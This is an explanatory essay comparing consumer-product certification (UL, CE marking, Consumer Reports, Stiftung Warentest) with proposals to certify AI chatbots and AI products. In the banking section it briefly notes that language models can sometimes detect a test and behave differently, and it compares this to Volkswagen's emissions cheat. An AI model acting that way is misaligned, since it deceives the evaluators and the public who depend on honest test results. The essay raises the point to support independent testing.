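# Could independent experts certify AI systems for the public, as consumer products are tested?

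## How consumer products are tested and certified

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Kettles, smoke alarms and child seats often carry the marks of such bodies, and most buyers could not check the wiring or the buckle themselves. Now that many people use artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots, researchers, companies and lawmakers have proposed certifying these systems too. The proposals take their methods and most of their vocabulary from consumer product testing, which independent laboratories have done since the 1890s.

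### Why buyers need an outside test

In December 1903 a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago killed more than 600 people. The theatre's extinguishers were useless. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* quotes a speech about them by William Henry Merrill, who founded the testing laboratory now known as UL. Merrill said a man had put ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tin tube and sold it for $3. A buyer could not tell this tube from a working extinguisher without trying it on a fire.

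The economist George Akerlof analysed markets of this kind in a 1970 paper, "The Market for 'Lemons'" ("lemon" is American slang for a bad used car). Akerlof argued that hidden quality hurts honest sellers as well as buyers, and can stop trade altogether. Suppose that half the used cars in a town are good and half are bad. A good car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer. A bad one is worth $3,000 to its owner and $4,000 to a buyer. Buyers value both kinds more than the owners do, so every car should sell. But a buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most the average value, $7,000, and the owners of good cars will refuse. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are left for sale, the price falls to $4,000 or less. With these values, good cars stay on the market only if they make up at least two thirds of the total, which raises the average value to $8,000 or more.

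If a trusted garage offers to test any car for $300, the owner of a good car can pay the fee, show buyers the result and sell the car for close to $10,000. The owner of a bad car skips the test because the car would fail, and buyers soon treat a missing test as a bad sign. Good and bad cars both sell again, at different prices.

Whether testing fixes the market depends on how often the garage is wrong. If it passes one bad car in ten, owners of bad cars have reason to apply, because a one-in-ten chance of getting over $5,000 more for the car is worth more than the $300 fee. Buyers then pay slightly less for every car that passes. If the garage passes four bad cars in ten, and all the owners of bad cars apply, a car that passes is worth less than $8,300 on average. That is less than a good car's value plus the fee, so owners of good cars stop selling again. A lax test can therefore leave the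 market no better than before and add the expense of fees.

### Four activities that people confuse

Outside judgements of products come from four different activities, which everyday speech tends to run together.

| | Who chooses the product? | Who pays? | Who sees the result? | What follows from failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative testing | The tester, who buys rival products in shops | Mostly readers, members and donors | Anyone who reads the published ratings | A poor rating; the product stays on sale |
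| Certification | The maker, who applies | The maker, through fees | The maker gets the test report; buyers see a mark or a listing | No mark; the maker can change the design and apply again |
| Audit | The company and the auditor, who agree what to examine, unless a law settles it | Usually the company under audit | Directors get the full report; outsiders get an opinion or a summary | Critical findings, which the company must answer to its board, investors or regulator |
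| Government approval | The law says which products need it; the maker applies | The maker, through fees, and taxpayers | Officials see the whole file; the public sees the decision | The maker may not sell the product |

Comparative testing ranks products against each other, whereas certification determines whether a product meets a set standard. A magazine can rank ten kettles from best to worst even if all ten hold valid certificates.

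An audit looks at a company more than at a thing on a shelf, and it usually depends on papers and people that outsiders never see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, build this into their definition of an audit for AI developers: outsiders verify a company's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against standards, with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Boards and executives would get the full report, and so in some cases would regulators, while the public could get a shortened one. The usual worry about audits concerns who sets the terms. In banking, writes Hand, in *Test AI, Against What?*, the firm hires the auditor and also decides what the auditor will look at. (Delicia Hand is a senior director at Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation.)

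Government approval is the only one of the four that always includes the power to keep a product off the market. Few household goods face requirements like those for new medicines in the United States. A company must run trials at its own expense, submit the data to the Food and Drug Administration, and get the agency's approval before it can sell the drug.

### Buying and comparing

Consumer Reports grew out of a labour dispute. In 1935 Consumers' Research, a testing organisation in New Jersey, fired employees who had tried to form a union, and sympathetic colleagues walked out. In February 1936 a group led by the economist Colston Warne founded Consumers Union, which published its first magazine that May, according to Duke University Libraries' *Early History*. Consumers Union changed its name to Consumer Reports in 2012.

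*Research & Testing* describes how Consumer Reports evaluates products. Staff study the market and members' interests, write the test protocols, and send shoppers, some of them anonymous, to buy the products at full price where other people buy them. The organisation accepts no free samples or advertising. Its tests draw on government and industry standards and on its own standards, which try to recreate everyday use. For many products, the ratings combine laboratory results with surveys of owners, because testing a new washing machine reveals little about how well it will work in its fourth year. The organisation has a testing budget of more than $30 million a year for about 10,000 products and services. Members and donors supply most of the money, though the organisation also sells manufacturers subscriptions to its data.

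Secret shopping is expensive, but it gives testers a product that nobody has prepared for them. Hand tells of a car dealer who learned after a sale who the customer had been. The dealer said he would have treated the buyer differently if he had known where the car was going.

Germany's federal parliament set up the country's equivalent, Stiftung Warentest, in 1964, after long opposition from industry. DW's *German Consumer Watchdog Turns 40* recounts that the Federation of German Industries argued that advertising already informed consumers well enough, and that the plan went ahead only after two court rulings and the intervention of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer. The first tests compared sewing machines and mixers. Stiftung Warentest now buys products anonymously, commissions outside laboratories to test them to its specifications, and grades them from "very good" to "unsatisfactory". Industry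 holds six of the eighteen seats on an advisory council that can veto planned projects.

The grades can affect sales. According to Monocle, the brand behind a top-rated olive oil reported that its sales in Germany had doubled. Monocle also reports that companies with good grades pay to advertise them. A grade on a label looks much like a certification mark, but the product's maker never applied for the test and could pay to use the grade only after earning it.

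### Certifying a kettle

UL began with support from insurers, who pay for fire damage. Its founder, Merrill, was a young electrical engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, where about 160,000 bulbs lit the grounds. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, he then opened a laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations, and ran its first test on 24 March 1894.

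After the Iroquois fire, Merrill wanted a sign that buyers could see on the product itself, and in 1906 UL started its label service for goods meant to save lives. (The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* dates the first label, for a fire extinguisher, to 1905.) By 1923 more than six million extinguishers had the mark, and UL marks now go on more than 22 billion products a year. UL Solutions, a for-profit company, does the certifying today and has begun to offer a mark for AI products.

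The process starts with a written standard. For kettles this is IEC 60335-2-15, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes standards for electrical goods. It supplements a general standard for household appliances. The contents page of an older edition, IEC (2002), lists hazards including live parts within reach of a finger, overheating, leaking current, moisture, wear, and "abnormal operation", such as switching the kettle on empty. The list has grown with experience and as designs have changed. IEC (2024) adds requirements for the strength of handles and clarifies how to test the connectors of cordless models. ILNAS, Luxembourg's standards office, also lists new pass criteria for impact tests on glass kettles among the changes.

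Standards of this sort take an average of six years to write in Europe, and in October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes that it expects will cut this to four, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

Next, the maker needs a laboratory and a certifier whose findings others will accept. Accreditation formally recognises that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026) explains that accreditation in the EU is a public task, not a commercial one. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration keeps a list of the laboratories it recognises for product safety testing.

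The maker sends in samples, and engineers check them against the standard clause by clause. A laboratory report on a water purifier, available through Wrist, illustrates the process for kettles too, since the same standard covers both. Each row of the form lists a clause, a requirement, a result and a verdict of pass, fail or "not applicable". One row requires kettles to have a mark showing how much water they can hold, unless they can't be filled beyond that amount. Engineers check hundreds of such requirements before a product can carry the certification logo.

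Someone who did not run the tests then reviews the results and decides whether to certify the product. If they approve it, the maker receives a certificate for that model and, because the certifier owns the mark, a licence to print the mark on it. The Trade Commissioner Service's *Six steps to CE marking for goods sold within the EU*, a Canadian government guide for exporters, says that makers can use the UL or Canadian Standards Association mark only after the respective organisation has found that the product meets the applicable standards.

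The certifier has tested only a few kettles, while the public will buy perhaps a hundred thousand others. Surveillance, meaning checks after certification, is meant to cover those others. *Fire Protection History Part 91.00* (Building Code Resource Library, 2012) reprints an early account by UL that describes inspectors at about 1,000 factories in the United States and Canada. They examined the output daily, or as often as necessary, and labelled only goods that matched the sample from the original test. In some industries, UL also followed up on labelled goods in the field.

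If later kettles no longer match the certified design, for example because the factory has switched to a cheaper thermostat, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate, and the maker must stop using the mark. Kettles already sold still carry the mark, and getting them back requires a recall by the maker or a public authority.

### The CE marking

Kettles throughout the European Union carry the letters CE. *CE marking*, an EU guide for manufacturers, describes the marking as the maker's own statement that the product met EU rules when it went on the market. It is usually not a certification mark, though it looks like one, and no central body grants permission to use it. If somebody alters the product after the sale, the statement may no longer hold.

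In the European Union, kettles fall under the rules for mains-powered equipment in *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014). The manufacturer compiles the technical file and declares "on his sole responsibility" that the product complies. According to the directive's preamble, the manufacturer is best placed to do the assessment because it knows the design and production process in detail. The manufacturer doesn't have to follow the official European standard. The European Union's *Conformity assessment* allows any other technical solution if the file explains how it satisfies the law. The CE marking on a kettle is therefore not evidence that an independent body certified it, though one may well have done so.

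According to the European Commission, EU law does not allow makers of riskier products, such as medical devices and some machinery, to check safety alone. They must use a "notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has appointed. When a notified body has taken part, its four-digit number appears beside the CE marking, though few shoppers can know that the number indicates an independent check. The EU's AI Act extends the CE marking to AI systems that it classes as high-risk.

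Self-declaration relies on officials to catch false declarations, but they check few products. In 2024 authorities checked 102 products for every million inhabitants of the EU, up from 82 the year before, Ashton reports. Between April and June 2025, customs and market inspectors checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces and found that 55 per cent broke the rules. The inspectors had picked out goods with a particular risk of breaking the rules, so the figure doesn't show how often products in general do. It does show that declarations can be very unreliable when there is little checking, as the lemons argument implies.

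### What makes a kettle testable

All these schemes, public or private, lean on some convenient facts about kettles. AI systems strain every one of them.

A kettle stays the same during testing and changes little over the following year. Software has already caused certifiers trouble because it keeps changing. In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observed that a constantly changing product is hard to certify, and that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may expire.

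Kettles of one model are also nearly identical, because one factory makes them all from the same drawings and parts. Engineers can therefore break a handful of samples in testing and apply the results to the whole production run.

The ways a kettle can fail are also well known. It can shock, scald, burn, leak or break, and the tests are based on more than a century of accidents with electrical appliances. New hazards still appear, as the recent clauses on handles and glass suggest, but slowly enough for a committee to keep the tests up to date.

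People also agree on what counts as failure, such as a kettle with an electrically live casing. Hand gives the example of car seats, which engineers cannot rate until somebody has defined what a seat must do to the forces of a 35-mile-an-hour collision. Hand writes that without criteria, testers sent to examine a market would come back with anecdotes.

Finally, a kettle boils water in a laboratory exactly as it does at home, because it cannot detect that it is being tested. Some cars now can, although Hand says that cars cannot detect that they are on a test track. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted millions of diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. The cars passed for years, until researchers measured their exhaust on ordinary roads.

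## The case for testing AI as an ordinary customer

Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by driving its cars on the road, as owners do. Consumer Reports argues for testing AI in a similar way. The product a maker hands over for testing differs from the one people get, so testers should obtain the public version as anonymous customers and judge how it affects the person using it.

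Hand applies the argument to banking, where AI systems now refuse loans, explain fees and answer customers' questions. Banks validate their own models, vendors vouch for their own practices, and government examiners announce their visits, so the company always knows who is checking. Even an honest demonstration to experts, using a well-chosen question, reveals little about the answer a customer will get when the rent is due. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently, which gives testers another reason to pose as customers.

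Banking rules leave a gap for such testers to fill. In April 2026 the US federal banking agencies replaced their guidance on "model risk", the danger that a bank's models will lead it to make bad decisions. Hand points out that the new guidance defines this risk as harm to the bank, such as financial losses or errors in its accounts. It also leaves out generative AI, the kind that writes text, because the technology is new and changing fast, so it does not cover the chatbots that customers talk to. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard*, an article launching the organisation's own standard, adds that a model can pass every check of this kind and still serve mainly to extract money from customers.

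### From the car lot to the app

Consumer Reports spends at least $30 million a year on testing, or roughly $3,000 for each product and service it covers. Most of its method also works for an app. Hand describes how staff download the app, open an account, deposit money and move small amounts around. When something goes wrong, they read the messages the app displays. Nobody at the company behind the app knows which account belongs to a tester.

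Consumer Reports came to AI through its evaluations of banking apps. In an interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI in Financial Services* (2026), a law firm's podcast, Hand recalls that around 2023 the team had only a handful of questions about machine learning. AI was already shaping what the apps did, but the team had no consistent standard for judging it. Hand had previously overseen consumer complaints at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for household finance. Hand says companies were wary of talking openly to a regulator, whereas Consumer Reports can take its findings to a company and give it a chance to fix the problem.

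### The Consumer Finance AI Standard

In mid-2026 Consumer Reports published a standard for AI products that handle people's money. Consumer Reports says the standard drew on its tests of payment apps, banking apps, cryptocurrency exchanges and investment platforms. Staff also reviewed more than 20 academic and regulatory sources and consulted academics, regulators, non-profits and financial companies. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity that funds research, paid part of the cost.

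Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* has nine principles:

- Security and trust: the product protects customers' money, identity and data.
- Privacy and data minimisation: the company uses only the data it needs.
- Transparency and accountability: customers can understand decisions about them, and somebody answers for mistakes.
- Honesty and non-manipulation: the product gives accurate answers, including unwelcome ones, and does not exploit customers' psychology.
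- Reliability and operational integrity: the product works accurately and consistently.
- Consumer agency and control: customers can question, override or stop what the product does for them.
- Duty of loyalty: the customer's financial interest comes before the company's.
- Fairness and nondiscrimination: customers' finances determine how the product treats them, and their personal characteristics do not.
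- Duty of vigor: the product points out customers' rights and options without waiting for them to ask.

Each principle breaks down into criteria, which set out what must be true of the product. Each criterion has indicators that are specific enough to check, and evaluation procedures describe how to check them. In Consumer Reports' *Reliability and Operational Integrity*, for instance, one criterion is that the product's output is correct, current and repeatable. One of its indicators is that different users who ask similar questions get consistent answers. Testers could check this by asking the same question from several accounts.

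### A refused car loan

Hand's main example is a woman who applies for a car loan in her bank's app. Within seconds she receives a refusal notice that gives her "credit profile" as the reason. The notice does not identify which part of the profile counted against her. It also leaves out that US law entitles her to a more specific reason, and that she can dispute wrong information or ask for a person to look at her file again. She closes the app and looks for a loan on worse terms. Hand does not accuse the bank of bad faith, and notes that somebody there may well have reviewed the notice.

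US examiners looked at car lenders that used AI to score applicants, in some cases with more than a thousand variables. LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, reports that some of these lenders had not done enough to ensure their refusal notices were legal, including in how they chose the reasons to list.

The woman's app first fails on transparency. Consumer Reports' *Transparency and Accountability* requires explanations of credit decisions to include specific reasons that customers can act on, and "credit profile" is not such a reason. Consumer Reports' *Duty of Vigor*, which covers what happens next, has three criteria and 14 indicators, several of which a tester could check in one conversation.

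Suppose the tester shows the notice to the app's AI assistant and asks what it means. To pass, the assistant must say in plain language that the reason is vague, state whether the customer has a right to challenge the refusal or get a human review, and explain where and how to do so. If the tester asks for help with a challenge, the assistant should set out the facts, the rights at issue and where to send the complaint, but it must not send anything until the tester confirms.

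An assistant can also fail by claiming too much. It must not say that the bank broke the law, and a footnote rules out words such as "illegal" and "pretextual". It has to distinguish mentioning a right that might apply from giving legal advice, and say when it is uncertain.

Further indicators apply when the assistant helps the woman find another loan. It should say whether the terms offered are above, at or below the market for someone with her credit rating, and show any competing offers. If the company has a commercial relationship with one of the lenders, the assistant must disclose it before presenting the comparison.

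Testers can check nearly all of this from the customer's side, because the duty concerns what appears on the screen. Hand argues that inspecting the model's insides would not reveal whether the app had told the woman about her rights. That is a good argument for testing as a customer, but no customer can check whether the reason given for a refusal is true. If the app had blamed high credit card debt, a tester could see that the reason was specific, but the score might have depended on something else. The examiners told lenders to test and validate their methods for picking reasons, which requires access to the scoring model.

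### Checking for unfair treatment

Testers need more than one account to detect discrimination. Consumer Reports' *Fairness and Nondiscrimination* calls for "synthetic test personas", invented customers who have the same finances but differ in characteristics such as sex or race. Testers then compare the product's responses and calculate whether chance could explain the differences.

Suppose an assistant encourages 60 of 100 male personas to apply for a car loan, but 45 of 100 female ones. If it treated both groups alike, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one in 25 tests. With the same percentages but only 20 personas in each group, 12 male and 9 female, chance would produce such a gap in about four in ten tests.

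The standard requires the company to run these tests, whether or not the law does. Under a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, unequal outcomes alone are no longer grounds for a claim under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. Consumer Reports opposed the change and argues that a company that does not test cannot know whether it discriminates.

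Outside testers can pose as different customers when testing a chatbot that gives advice. Doing the same with loan applications is riskier, because testers who invent details on a real application may break laws against making false statements to lenders.

Customers also can't see much of what the principle covers. Eight of its 13 indicators concern the company's impact assessments, records and legal compliance. One requires tamper-resistant logs of the data, model version and reasoning behind each financial decision. Somebody would have to go into the company to check these, so Consumer Reports can only partly test its own standard with its best-known method.

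Hand presents the standard as an addition to other checks, not a replacement for banks' management of model risk or for a certification body. The procedures are public so that a laboratory can run them, a bank can try them on its own product before launch, and a regulator can cite them. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) does suggest "certification models" as one way for companies to show that they comply, but warns that voluntary schemes cannot replace binding law.

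### What consumer organisations have found

Several European consumer organisations have already tested chatbots as a customer would, usually with questions that their own experts can answer. Euroconsumers' *The misleading maze of Bing Chat* describes a very simple early test, in which testing organisations in Italy, Spain, Portugal and Belgium each asked Microsoft's chatbot which vacuum cleaner that organisation recommended. The chatbot gave the wrong answer all four times.

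In September 2025 the British organisation Which? put 40 common questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 questions, so there were 228 answers in total. Experts, including staff from Which?'s money and legal helplines, judged each answer on accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility. Ethical responsibility included whether an answer gave clear warnings, for example to consult a doctor.

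The researchers also included a question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording in each subject, according to Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*. In one, they asked how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, when the limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led savers to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it.

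In 2026 Which? put 15 questions about money to the free versions of five tools.

| Tool | 2025 score (40 questions, four subjects) | 2026 score (15 questions, money only) |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% |
| Gemini | 69% | 68% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% |
| Meta AI | 55% | Not tested |

Both the questions and the marking scheme changed in 2026, so the lower scores do not necessarily mean that the tools got worse. Perplexity's fall from first place to joint last shows how much a ranking can depend on such choices. It did worst on ethical responsibility, scoring 47 per cent against Gemini's 69. Accuracy scores in 2026 ranged from 58 to 67 per cent. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist, and two tools quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

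Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, which is a fair criticism of any small test. OpenAI replied that its own tests, with ChatGPT's search tool switched on, had produced different results. That is a weaker defence against a consumer test because, as Laughlin notes, such options are often off by default, and customers who never find the setting get answers without it.

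Which?'s 2025 set-up also differed slightly from an ordinary customer's. Researchers used a clean browser and reset the computer to the same starting point before each run. This kept one question from influencing the next and made the comparison fairer, but many regular users have accounts with saved preferences and old conversations.

In the summer of 2026, Germany's Stiftung Warentest described typical symptoms to five chatbots. Kurier's *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT did best this time, but that people should not rely on the answers. A Swiss university tested ten chatbots on 331 tasks for the consumer television programme *Kassensturz*. Microsoft publicised Copilot's "Good" rating, much as food companies advertise good grades from Stiftung Warentest.

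The Portuguese consumer association DECO (2026) came closer to Hand's method. In February 2026 its testers contacted 24 companies, three chosen at random from each of eight sectors, without warning them or revealing who was asking. The testers requested information, complained about bills, asked about contracts, and examined 14 customer-service chatbots and 21 online forms.

Most of the chatbots sorted requests and sent people elsewhere, often to a form or a page of common questions. Very few could register a complaint themselves. Most offered a way to reach a human, but it could take several exchanges or repeated requests. The number of steps made it hard to complain, though DECO found little wording that openly discouraged complaints. A test of the underlying AI model would have missed this, because the obstacles came from how companies had set up the service around it.

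### Telling products apart

Apart from Meta AI, the tools in Which?'s tests scored within a few points of each other. The gaps are wider in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von KI-Chatbots*, a guide to paid chat subscriptions by a company that compares AI models. It lists each plan's price and features beside a score for its model. Buyers could not have relied on price to predict these scores. Perplexity Pro and Poe Pro both cost $20 a month, but scored 55 and 44. SuperGrok scored 54 at $30 a month, and Mistral's Le Chat Pro scored 30 at $15.

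These scores describe models more than the products people use. For three of the four plans, the guide gives the score of a model at a "high" or "max" setting, which many customers may never choose.

Artificial Analysis also measures how often models guess when they lack the answer to a question. A buyer could easily misread this rate, because it doesn't show how often a model lacks the answer. A model that lacks the answer to 10 per cent of questions and guesses on 60 per cent of those would get about 6 questions in 100 wrong. A second model that lacks the answer to 60 per cent and guesses on only 12 per cent of those would get about 7 wrong. The second model is more likely to admit that it lacks an answer, but it is much less useful because it can answer far fewer questions.

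Consumer Reports gets most of its money from members and donors, but other testers have different sources of income. Which? sells subscriptions, including one to its money advice for £49 a year, and runs an endorsement scheme for businesses that want to use its findings. Artificial Analysis sells research subscriptions and private testing to businesses, including AI companies.

### Money and permission

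Consumer organisations may not have the money to test AI on a useful scale. The products cost little to buy, since many chatbots are free, but judging them takes far more work. Which?'s experts had to mark 228 answers from six tools on five criteria, which meant making 1,140 judgements.

The results also go out of date quickly, unlike a washing machine's rating, which can help buyers for years. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* (2026) notes that the big chat tools get major releases and smaller updates several times a year. A chatbot's rating may therefore describe a version that is no longer available. When OpenAI replied to Which?'s first test, its latest default model was GPT-5, and by the second test it was pointing to GPT-5.5.

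Testers can share the work. In one study, 22 public broadcasters pooled their journalists to check how four AI assistants handled the news, and found that the assistants misrepresented it 45 per cent of the time, according to DW. Publishing test procedures also helps, because other organisations can then reuse them instead of designing their own. Automated tests can cover more models more often, though they tend to leave out the rest of the product. But no consumer organisation could test the chatbot of every bank, insurer and phone company. DECO tested only three companies per sector. Testers will keep choosing popular products, so the makers of other products won't face this kind of test.

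Testers may also lack permission. Someone who types 40 questions into a chatbot is using it normally, but a thorough test with personas might need thousands of questions from many accounts. Chatbot companies' terms of service commonly restrict automated use and attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company can close the accounts if it objects. Banks must verify their customers' identities, so testing their AI as a customer requires real people willing to open accounts in their own names. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, had a related problem when it studied chatbots' answers about German state elections in 2024. Barriers to data access greatly restricted its work on chatbots other than Microsoft's Copilot.

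Consumer Reports wants lawmakers to fund independent testing, protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and require companies to give evaluators reasonable access. Legal protection would let testers keep posing as customers. If they tested through access provided by the company, it would know which accounts were theirs and could treat them differently, as the car dealer admitted he would have done.

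## The case for a certification mark that makers apply for

A company that applies for certification opens its records to the assessors and pays for the assessment. A secret shopper cannot inspect those records, and the company may close the shopper's accounts. Supporters of voluntary certification expect careful companies to accept the inspection and the fee, because a visible mark would let them prove their care to buyers and earn more as a result.

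*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), published by the Digital Trust Council in July, argues for a certification mark that makers apply for. It distinguishes "responsible AI", the precautions a company takes internally, from "trustworthy AI", whose good results outsiders can verify. The paper compares AI systems to cars. Car buyers rely on standards, tests and production certificates rather than the dealer's word that the factory follows good safety practices, and someone tracks accidents for as long as the model is on the road.

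### Why care does not pay

Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe three gaps that keep companies from being rewarded for trustworthy AI. One is that buyers cannot tell a careful company from one that only advertises care, so neither can charge more. Akerlof described the same problem in the market for used cars. Investors also struggle to tell these companies apart. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

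Publishing more about its products can put an honest company at a disadvantage. A company that documents its model's weaknesses gives regulators, rivals and opposing lawyers a guide to them, while a competitor that keeps quiet avoids that risk. Buyers also cannot verify what a company publishes.

Another gap is that most evaluators examine a model's answers under controlled conditions before release. DECO's tests in Portugal showed that the effect on people depends on the whole product, including its interface, its safeguards and the company's policies. Models and their users also change after release. The United States requires incident reporting in aviation but has no standard, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures.

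Evaluators look almost entirely for harm, so a homework app could pass every safety test without teaching children anything. Once a company has met the minimum requirements, it has little reason to find out whether its product does any good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues think these gaps have to close at the same time. Better measures will not change what companies do unless buyers pay for good results, which they cannot do until someone has measured the results.

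### Ten existing schemes

The paper grades ten existing schemes to find out whether any already closes the gaps. It rates each one from public documents as strong, partial or none on several criteria. (The text mentions eight criteria, but the table shows seven.) Four matter most for a certification mark: evidence of an AI system's impact on people, outside assurance, coverage of the system's whole life, and a signal that buyers can use.

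| Scheme | Impact | Assurance | Whole life | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and its assessment tools | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| OECD AI principles and guidance | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| US government's AI Risk Management Framework | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
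| ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | None | Strong | Strong | None |
| HELM Safety, Stanford's tests for models | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| Digital Trust Label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Companies' own toolkits, such as Microsoft's | Partial | None | Partial | None |

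None of the ten requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. Only the Digital Trust Label, from the Swiss Digital Initiative, earned a "strong" rating for its market signal. Papakonstantinou and colleagues say that consumers recognise its mark and that it has documented value when organisations choose suppliers. They regard CertifAIEd, from IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards, as progress towards measuring benefits, but question whether companies have enough reason to adopt it and whether it can work on a large scale.

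The authors graded the schemes by their own judgement, and their criteria favour the kind of scheme they want to build. Sets of tests for models, such as HELM Safety, were never meant to guide shoppers. The comparison still supports the narrower point that no scheme combines sound management, limits on risk, verified benefits and a mark with several levels.

### What the new certificate would require

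Papakonstantinou and colleagues set five requirements for a scheme that would fill the gap:

- Comparable results: buyers can rank one system against another.
- Whole products in use: assessors examine the model together with its interface, its users and the company's policies, and keep doing so after release.
- Benefits as well as risks: assessors use shared measures of what the product does for people.
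- Independent governance: the certifier has no conflict of interest with the AI industry, publishes its methods, and faces regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent verdicts.
- A usable signal: the result is simple enough for companies to compete on.

The certificate would come in tiers, an idea borrowed from LEED, an American rating system for green buildings that awards certificates at four levels. Architects earn credit for energy, water, materials and other features, and a building does not have to excel at all of them. The other model is medicine, where doctors rank evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials.

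An AI product that was safe and transparent, but too new to have long-term results, could get an entry-level certificate. Higher levels would require stronger evidence of benefit. For a debt-advice chatbot, the entry level might require safety tests and incident records, and a higher level might require proof that users ended up with less debt than similar people who never used it. The proposal also calls for a minimum standard for risk, because without one a chatbot could offset dangerous advice with a good score for transparency. It does not specify the number of tiers or the threshold for each.

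According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, leading AI developers already keep the test results, monitoring logs and incident records that certification would need, so certifiers would mainly have to standardise and verify them. This is convincing for the entry level but much less so for the higher ones, because they also report that nobody has a mature, widely used way to measure benefit. They expect to raise the thresholds as measurement improves, so for some years the mark would mostly certify an absence of known harm.

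One legal objection is that elected lawmakers should set the rules, since voluntary schemes lack their authority and enforcement power. The proposal calls for both legislation and voluntary certification. Law would set the minimum, technical standards would turn it into specific requirements, and certifiers would check products against those standards. Certification could also start before legislation is finished, and the proposal cites Connecticut's new pilot for independent verifiers as a sign that lawmakers see the need.

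Another objection, perhaps the most practical according to the paper, is that buyers may not care about certification and may keep choosing by price, convenience or brand. The paper proposes building the certificate into purchasing rules, investors' checks and insurance prices, so that it affects decisions even when the final user ignores it.

### UL's certificate for AI products

Companies can already apply to two schemes launched in 2025. One is run by UL Solutions, which also certifies kettles. It published UL 3115 on 31 October 2025 and announced certification under it three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 is an "Outline of Investigation", a set of criteria that UL writes for new technology that lacks an established UL standard. This is quicker than waiting for a full standard, but the criteria have had less time to be tested in practice than those for kettles.

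UL 3115 has three "pillars". The technical one includes reliability and risk management, the ethical one fairness and privacy, and the governance one record-keeping and management over the product's life. It supplements the standards for particular products, so a circuit breaker with AI functions would still have to meet the requirements for circuit breakers. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* describes an evaluation that may include these stages:

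1. Scope: UL and the applicant define the product's intended use and AI functions, choose the requirements that apply, and set the boundaries of the evaluation.
2. Product and interface: UL reviews what the user sees and, where relevant, whether the user can control or override the AI.
3. Quality and risk management: UL reviews the applicant's practices and its evidence that staff follow them.
4. Design and testing: UL reviews evidence about how the applicant designed and tested the product, including its cybersecurity where relevant.
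5. Decision: UL reports its findings, supports the applicant in fixing problems, and decides whether to certify.
6. Mark: a successful product may qualify for the UL Mark.

Customer-service applications built on language models are eligible, but the first certificates went to products that few consumers will see. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced that it had certified Omniconn Platform 4.0, which runs equipment in buildings, and an energy management system from Qcells.

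The Qcells system uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and other data to plan a data centre's energy use. UL Solutions' *Assessing AI Safety of Qcells’ Data Center Energy Management System Control Component* explains how UL evaluated it. UL compared Qcells' documents with the requirements and audited whether staff followed the documented processes. It also watched demonstrations, including some of how the product behaved when something went wrong. The evaluation included stress tests, and Qcells did some of the testing itself.

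Engineers who test a kettle know in advance what it must do. For the Qcells product, UL based its definition of "intended behavior" on the system's documented design, Qcells' own risk assessment and the applicable requirements. The product also does a narrow job, and an operator must approve each plan before any equipment carries it out. A chatbot gets questions on every subject from people who may act on the answer alone, so success with the Qcells product is weak evidence that the same method would work for a chatbot.

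The certificate also covers less than a casual reader might think. UL's announcement first names the whole energy management system, but the case study shows that UL evaluated one "AI-based control component" within it. A buyer who sees only the mark could miss the difference.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

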